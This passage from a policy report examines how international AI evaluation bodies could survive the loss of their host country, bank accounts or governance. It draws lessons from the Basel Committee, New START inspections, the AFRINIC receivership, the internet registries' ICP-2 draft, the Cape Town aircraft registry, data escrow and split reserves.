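A network can start quickly. The AI institutes launched theirs six months after the Seoul statement, and no parliament had to ratify it. They can also change the network's work programme at a meeting. Ortino gives similar reasons for the survival of the Basel Committee, where regulators can revise informal standards as banking changes. Many countries outside the committee also apply its standards.

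Government testers may also have access to classified information. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, they may need information that no government would give to an international staff. The British institute works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, and the American centre coordinates with the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. This access is probably the best argument for having national institutes run dangerous tests. Other members benefit less from it, though, since the British institute might tell its Kenyan counterpart that a model had failed but not why.

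Ortino argues that the Basel Committee's members wanted financial stability but also wanted to protect their own banks, and that the resulting compromises were weak. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the Committee's standards relied heavily on banks' own assessments of their risks. Some countries applied the standards only partly and faced no legal penalty. AI institutes could repeat this mistake by accepting developers' own test results to avoid putting a national company at a disadvantage.

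Members can also leave the AI network easily. WAICO's treaty requires a year's notice to withdraw, but the United States could stop sending anyone to the network's meetings without notice. The network would then lose the country where most of the leading developers are based.

China's absence is a separate weakness. The network can test Chinese models that anyone can download, but it has no Chinese institute to arrange access to unreleased ones, and Beijing has little reason to trust its findings. American and Chinese officials belong to both financial networks, which suggests that an informal network need not exclude rivals. Including them may be harder in AI, since central bankers have a strong shared interest in avoiding a banking crisis, while American officials now describe some foreign AI systems as those of "adversaries".

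### Tests are easier to share than inspections

A network is well suited to agreeing on how to test AI models. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the network focus on work that benefits from cooperation, such as setting common standards for developers' safety frameworks. Members can also divide up tests of published models. For example, Kenya's institute is better placed than Britain's to check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili, and the members already agree that evaluators should consider different languages.

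Cross-checking test results is harder for unreleased models but still possible. If three institutes each have their own access agreement, they can run the same test separately and compare scores. The developer would have to let them share the results, and each institute would still have to follow its own country's secrecy laws. Three similar scores would be more convincing than one, especially if one of the governments had a commercial interest in the model.

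Inspecting a data centre requires powers that a network does not have. A Japanese official has no authority in Texas and cannot demand to see the chips there. Without an agreement, the official could be refused a visa, searched or even arrested. The network's American member could inspect the site and send the others a report, but a country that suspected the United States of cheating would be unlikely to accept it.

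Governments can arrange inspections without founding an organisation. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and the treaty protected the inspectors from arrest. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty had no neutral inspectorate that could keep working or report what it could no longer check.

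AI institutes could inspect each other's data centres if their governments signed a treaty that gave inspectors access and immunity. The institutes would also need to stop requiring consensus on inspection reports, because otherwise the inspected country could block a finding against itself.

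## Which safeguards let a body survive the loss of its home?

A body that loses its bank account, its board or its host state can survive if it has money elsewhere, copies of its records and an agreed successor. It would still have to obey its home courts and could still face US sanctions, but it might gain the months it needs to move or win its case. Organisations have already used emergency payments, replacement operators and moves abroad in crises. The most detailed plan, from the internet address registries, is still a draft.

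### The registries' plan for a failing member

ICANN recognises regional internet registries under a 2001 policy called ICP-2. Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* explains that ICP-2 has ten criteria for admitting a registry but no procedure for removing one. The heads of the five registries asked for a revision in November 2023, two months after a court put AFRINIC in receivership. The ASO AC, a committee with members from all five regions, wrote the proposed replacement, the *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*.

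The draft requires an audit of every registry at least once every five years. Between audits, ICANN can review a specific problem on its own initiative or at the request of the other registries or 15 percent of the registry's members. An audit of AFRINIC in 2020 might have found that its bylaws had no workable provision for a year without a members' meeting.

If a registry breaks the rules, it first gets a "rehabilitation plan" and time to carry it out. If that fails, ICANN can derecognise the registry, but only if three of the other four registries support the decision. The derecognised registry then loses its official role and must hand its services to a successor.

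A quarter of a registry's members can also propose derecognition. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026), from the registries' joint organisation, calls this threshold "deliberately high". It looks lower for AFRINIC, where a quarter of the members is fewer than 600. One party reportedly held over 800 powers of attorney in the AFRINIC election that the receiver annulled in 2025. The draft governance document has no rule on powers of attorney, so a company with that many could perhaps propose derecognition, though it would still have to convince ICANN and three registries.

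For sudden failures, the draft provides for a "Temporary Emergency Operator" that can run some or all of a registry's services for 90 days at a time. Either the registry or ICANN can call in the operator, though ICANN can do so only with three of the other four registries. One 90-day term would have been just long enough to cover the twelve-week freeze on AFRINIC's accounts, but covering the three years since its receivership began would have taken about a dozen renewals.

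Each registry must also regularly share its records and systems with the emergency operator, under escrow or similar controls. This is probably the most valuable rule in the draft, because a court may forbid a handover later. The order that put AFRINIC in receivership barred AFRINIC from accepting a takeover, and a cautious receiver might have refused to give the registry's data to anyone. An agreement among registries can't override such an order, but an operator that already had a copy of the data could start work.

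ICANN has used a similar arrangement for top-level domains. In December 2017 the British registry Nominet took over .wed, a tiny domain for weddings, after its operator failed. No one was contesting .wed in court, so the case is good evidence that the technical handover works, but not that it would work if a judge opposed it.

The committee delivered its draft on 28 July 2026, according to the NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline*. Approval was due in the last quarter of the year. In September, however, the registries and ICANN still had to decide on the procedure, and they do not seem to have adopted the draft since. Once it is in force, each registry will have three years to meet any new obligations.

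### The aircraft registry in Dublin

Banks that finance aircraft need to know who else has a claim on the planes. The 2001 *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (the Cape Town Convention) provides for an international registry of such claims. A lender with a registered claim generally takes priority over one who registered later or not at all. Aviation Finance's *Irish-based International Registry of Mobile Assets contract renewed for five more years* describes the millionth registration, for an engine that a Singaporean company leased to a Malaysian airline with financing from a German bank.

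Aviareto, a company in Dublin, runs the registry under a contract with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency in Montreal that supervises the registry. Aviareto is a joint venture between SITA, the airline communications company, and the Irish government, according to SITA's *Aviareto confirms Ireland at the center of global aviation* (2019).

Under the convention, ICAO, as supervisor, owns all proprietary rights in the databases and archives, so Aviareto's creditors could not claim them as the company's property. Article 17, as printed in the Government of Canada's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment*, also lets the supervisor dismiss the operator. The supervisor must then ensure that a new operator gets the rights it needs to keep the registry running.

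Article 27 makes the registry's assets, documents, databases and archives "inviolable and immune from seizure or other legal or administrative process". The supervisor can waive this protection, but the company cannot.

The registry's operator must still compensate people for losses that result directly from its errors or from most malfunctions, and must carry insurance for this. Irish courts hear the claims, and claimants have a right to the documents they need. The International Registry of Mobile Assets also says users can take complaints about its operation to ICAO if they are not satisfied within 30 days. An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement, which protects the records but leaves the operator liable for its mistakes.

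No hostile court or government seems to have tested the immunity clause. It binds only countries that have joined the convention, and it protects the registry's data much better than the company. An Irish court could presumably still put Aviareto in receivership.

An AI treaty organisation could similarly own the test records and hire a company to run the tests. If the company went into receivership, the organisation could give the records to a new contractor. Replacing the testers would be harder than replacing the operator of an aircraft registry, because a registry runs mostly on software, while an evaluator depends on a few dozen specialists. The organisation should also sign the access agreements with developers itself, so that they would not end with the company.

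ICANN has taken a similar view of internet addresses. Six days after Cloud Innovation asked a court to dissolve AFRINIC, ICANN's chief executive wrote in a letter that the addresses "are not assets of AFRINIC" (Lindqvist, 2025). A Mauritian judge does not have to accept that letter, whereas a treaty like the Cape Town Convention binds the countries that join it.

### Copies in another country

In a data escrow, an outside agent holds a copy of an organisation's data and releases it only after an agreed event, such as the appointment of a receiver. ICANN's contracts provided for escrow, but ICANN had not put the system into operation when RegisterFly, an American company that sold domain names, collapsed in 2007. So ICANN had to go to court for the customer records before another company could take over the domains.

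An evaluator could deposit copies of its test records, testing software and contracts with an escrow agent abroad. The escrow agreement should give a named successor its own right to the copies. Otherwise a receiver, who controls the evaluator's property, could tell the agent to send them back.

Some governments keep copies of their data on servers in other countries. Estonia stores important government databases at a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a server room that is inviolable under a 2017 agreement between the two countries. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government data could leave the country, and officials then moved many databases to foreign cloud services. The copies helped the government keep working during the war, but much of the data went to American companies, so the same arrangement would not protect an evaluator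 from US sanctions.

A body that waits for a crisis may find the law forbids it to export its data. Kenny Huang, who chairs the organisation that runs Taiwan's domain registry, raises this problem in CircleID's *Resilience vs. Sovereignty*. He also asks whether a replacement operator would have enough expertise if key technical staff were trapped in the original country.

An evaluator with forty staff could keep eight of them at a second site and have them run real tests there every month. If the first site closed, those eight would already know the software and have working passwords.

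### Moving the seat

The International Labour Organization moved its headquarters from Geneva to Montreal in 1940, when Germany and its allies had almost surrounded Switzerland. About forty staff went to offices at McGill University and kept the organisation running through the war. Its director had first hoped to move to the United States, but the American government declined.

A relocation clause settles in advance who decides on a move and where the body will go. It has to take effect early, because a court can forbid a move, as the Mauritian court did when it put AFRINIC in receivership. The registries' draft also requires a registry's headquarters and place of incorporation to be in the region it serves, so AFRINIC could move to Botswana but not to Geneva.

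Contracts are another obstacle. Kenny Huang doubts that a registry could transfer tens of thousands of membership contracts to a new legal entity without harming members' rights. He also expects members to disagree about whether to leave and where to go. John Curran, the head of the North American registry, commented on the article that the choice of emergency operator matters less than being clear about who gave it its mandate.

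An evaluator that works with five developers has a much easier task. It could set up a dormant foundation in a second country now and have each developer agree in its access contract that the foundation may take over from the evaluator. If the evaluator has a purpose lock, the foundation would probably need a matching one before it could receive the evaluator's assets.

### Why arbitration would not stop a freeze

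An arbitration clause sends disputes to private arbitrators, and most courts will then leave the main decision to them. Arbitrators might have settled AFRINIC's contract dispute in a year or two.

Arbitration probably could not have prevented the bank freeze, because courts usually keep the power to make temporary orders while arbitrators work. The registries' draft requires any arbitration system to allow "non-waivable court supervision for interim measures". This supervision protects a member whose addresses a registry is about to take away, but it also exposes the registry to freezing orders.

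A developer and an evaluator could make a narrower agreement, such as one in which the developer promises not to ask a court to freeze the money the evaluator needs for three months of salaries. A judge might not feel bound by the promise, but the developer would at least have to explain why it was breaking its word.

### Twelve million euros in one bank or three

Suppose an evaluator spends €2 million a month and has €12 million in reserve and no income. If €9 million is in one bank and a court freezes that account, the remaining €3 million lasts six weeks. If the evaluator instead has €4 million in each of three countries and loses access to one account, the remaining €8 million lasts four months. It would survive a freeze as long as AFRINIC's only in the second case.

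| What happens | €9 million in one bank, €3 million in another | €4 million in each of three countries |
|---|---|---|
| A court freezes one account (the larger, if they differ) | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Sanctions lead two banks to stop payments | No money | 2 months |
| A court forbids the evaluator to spend money held anywhere | No money | No money |

The last row shows the limit of this safeguard, because a worldwide freezing order binds the evaluator wherever it keeps its money. The table assumes that the order lacks the exception for ordinary business expenses that English courts usually include.

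Sanctions could also close all three accounts in the same week, since banks in Zurich, Singapore and São Paulo may all rely on American banks for dollar payments. Using other currencies helps a little. A payment in francs between two Swiss banks doesn't have to go through New York, but either bank may still worry about its own dollar business. Holding several currencies also exposes the evaluator to exchange-rate losses. If a third of its money fell 10 percent against the euro, the evaluator would lose €400,000, or about six days' spending.

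The evaluator can also prepare for the loss of a supplier, as the ICC did by arranging to replace its American office software. A second contract with a cloud company outside the United States could help, provided the evaluator regularly ran its tests there to find faults before it needed the service. If the EU activated its blocking statute, European suppliers might be slower to drop a sanctioned customer.

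### A reserve that other registries hold

The five internet registries have had a shared emergency fund since 2015. Each registry pledges a sum and keeps it in its own accounts until someone needs it, which they chose as a simpler arrangement than creating a separate entity or putting money in escrow. According to the NRO's *Joint RIR Stability Fund*, the pledges came to about $2.65 million in October 2022, including $100,000 from AFRINIC, which is based in Mauritius. The other registries are in the United States, Australia, Uruguay and the Netherlands, so a Mauritian court could not easily freeze their share.

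The freeze on AFRINIC's accounts was an obvious occasion to use the fund. Four days after the freeze began, AFRINIC (2021) said it had approached the other registries about the fund. But in November, Holen (2021), the head of RIPE NCC, told a meeting in *AFRINIC Case Update* that AFRINIC had not yet made a request. His board had already authorized him to act on one. The two statements are compatible if AFRINIC had asked informally but had not sent the formal application.

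Af-IX, an association of African internet exchange points, appealed for donations to support AFRINIC's staff. The court that had frozen AFRINIC's accounts at first refused to relax the freeze, but later released some of the money for vital expenses in July and August, according to AFRINIC's *CEO's Monthly Updates* (2021), though some staff received their July salaries late. The court therefore did more to keep AFRINIC running than the emergency fund did.

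The fund's rules would have caused more trouble later, because the affected registry's board must request support and AFRINIC had no working board by 2023. The heads of the registries must also approve payments unanimously, although the new draft no longer requires unanimity to bring in an emergency operator.

AI evaluators could set up a similar fund among themselves. To avoid AFRINIC's problem, the fund could pay the first month automatically if a member's bank confirmed that a court order had stopped the member's payroll.

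### What the safeguards cost

Every extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. If each copy has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one of three copies is 5.9 percent. An evaluator rarely needs a backup of the weights, because the developer has the original. The evaluator could keep the weights in one place and send only its test records abroad.

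Some of those records are dangerous too, such as test questions about biological weapons. The evaluator could encrypt them and divide the key among five people in different countries, so that any three could open the files together. A government that arrested one or two of these people could not read them. But if three of the five were unavailable, the evaluator could not open its own backup.

ICANN divides control over the cryptographic key that protects the root zone among trusted outsiders, several of whom normally have to attend in person when ICANN uses the key. In April 2020 the pandemic kept them from travelling, so some mailed ICANN's staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and watched the procedure by video. This worked, but it meant trusting the staff they were supposed to check.

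If an institution opens a second seat in another country, opponents can also sue it there. If an evaluator in Geneva opened an office and a bank account in Amsterdam, a developer with a €40 million claim could use a quick Dutch procedure to freeze that account. The evaluator might still accept this risk for a small office, but it should keep most of its money elsewhere.

Split control can also delay urgent decisions. Suppose testers discover on a Friday evening that a published model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. If the Geneva and Amsterdam boards both have to approve a warning, it may not reach governments until Monday. Either office should be able to send such a warning alone. Moving the records or the reserve could still require approval from both boards.
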